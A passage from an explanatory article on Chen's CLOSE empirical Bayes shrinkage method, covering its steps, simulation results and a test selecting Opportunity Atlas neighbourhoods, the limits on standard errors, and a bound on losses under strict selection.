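V = m(σ) + k(σ) × W,

where m(σ) is the average true value of options with standard error σ, k(σ) is the standard deviation of their true values, and W has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution for every σ. The method has three steps:

- Estimate m(σ) as the average score of options with standard errors near σ, and k(σ)² as the variance of those scores minus σ².
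- Subtract m(σ) from each score and divide by k(σ). The standardised values no longer depend on the standard error, so an ordinary empirical Bayes method can estimate the distribution of W.
- Calculate the expected value of W for each option and convert it back to the original scale.

If W is normal, the result is the shrinkage formula with m(σ) and k(σ) in place of a single mean and standard deviation. Chen prefers to estimate the shape of W from the data by maximum likelihood, without assuming a particular family of distributions.

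In the earlier example of programmes in classes, where every score shrinks by half, k(σ) equals σ and m(σ) is constant. Chen points out that researchers who divide each estimate by its standard error before shrinking it in effect assume both of these things.

To test the method, Chen simulated data that resembled 15 of the Atlas's measures and compared how much each method reduced the mean squared error of the raw estimates with the reduction from using the true distributions. When Chen first adjusted the estimates for neighbourhood characteristics such as the poverty rate, standard shrinkage achieved 72 percent of that reduction for the median measure, and CLOSE achieved 95 percent. Without the adjustment, the figures were 31 and 86 percent.

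Chen also used the real estimates to select the top third of neighbourhoods in each of the 20 largest commuting zones, imitating a programme in Seattle that helped poor families move to promising neighbourhoods. Nobody knows the true values, so Chen split each estimate in two by adding random noise to make one version and subtracting a multiple of the same noise to make the other. With the right multiple, the errors of the two versions are independent. Chen used one version to choose the neighbourhoods and the other to estimate how good they were, which is equivalent to remeasuring the chosen neighbourhoods without collecting new data.

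| Average in the selected neighbourhoods | Raw estimates | Standard shrinkage | CLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rank, all children | 47.31 | 47.45 | 47.45 |
| Income rank, Black children | 38.07 | 38.23 | 38.65 |
| Chance of reaching the top fifth, Black children | 7.80% | 6.77% | 10.20% |
| Chance of reaching the top fifth, Black boys | 6.75% | 5.66% | 9.36% |

Standard shrinkage does worse than no shrinkage in the last two rows, and it did so for four of the 15 measures overall. For the median measure, the gain from replacing standard shrinkage with CLOSE was 2.6 times the gain from replacing raw estimates with standard shrinkage. The Seattle programme used the measure in the first row. Precision and value are only weakly related for that measure, and the choice of method made almost no difference.

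A simple version of CLOSE does nearly as well. It assumes that W is normal and that m(σ) is a straight line in log σ, with a similarly simple curve for the variance. When the measure is Black children's chance of reaching the top fifth, the neighbourhoods it selects average 9.98 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from letting the average depend on the standard error, which requires only ordinary regression.

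The method needs standard errors known independently of the score. A valuer who is typically off by 20 percent might report a standard error equal to 20 percent of each valuation, but that figure is wrong by the same proportion as the valuation, so it adds no information. Percentages have a similar problem because the usual standard error of a percentage is calculated from the percentage itself. Chen notes that taking the arcsine of the square root removes this automatic link between the percentage and its standard error, although the number of people each percentage is based on may still predict the true value.

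Very hard selection puts more strain on the estimates. Chen proves that when someone selects m options out of n, the average value of those options falls short of the best achievable by at most

2√(n/m) × the root-mean-square error in the adjusted values,

where the error is the distance from the values that someone who knew the true distributions would calculate. The multiplier is 3.5 for selecting the top third and 63 for selecting one option in 1,000. Chen suspects that the actual losses are smaller. Even so, an adjustment that performs well for the top third of neighbourhoods comes with a much weaker guarantee for the single best one.
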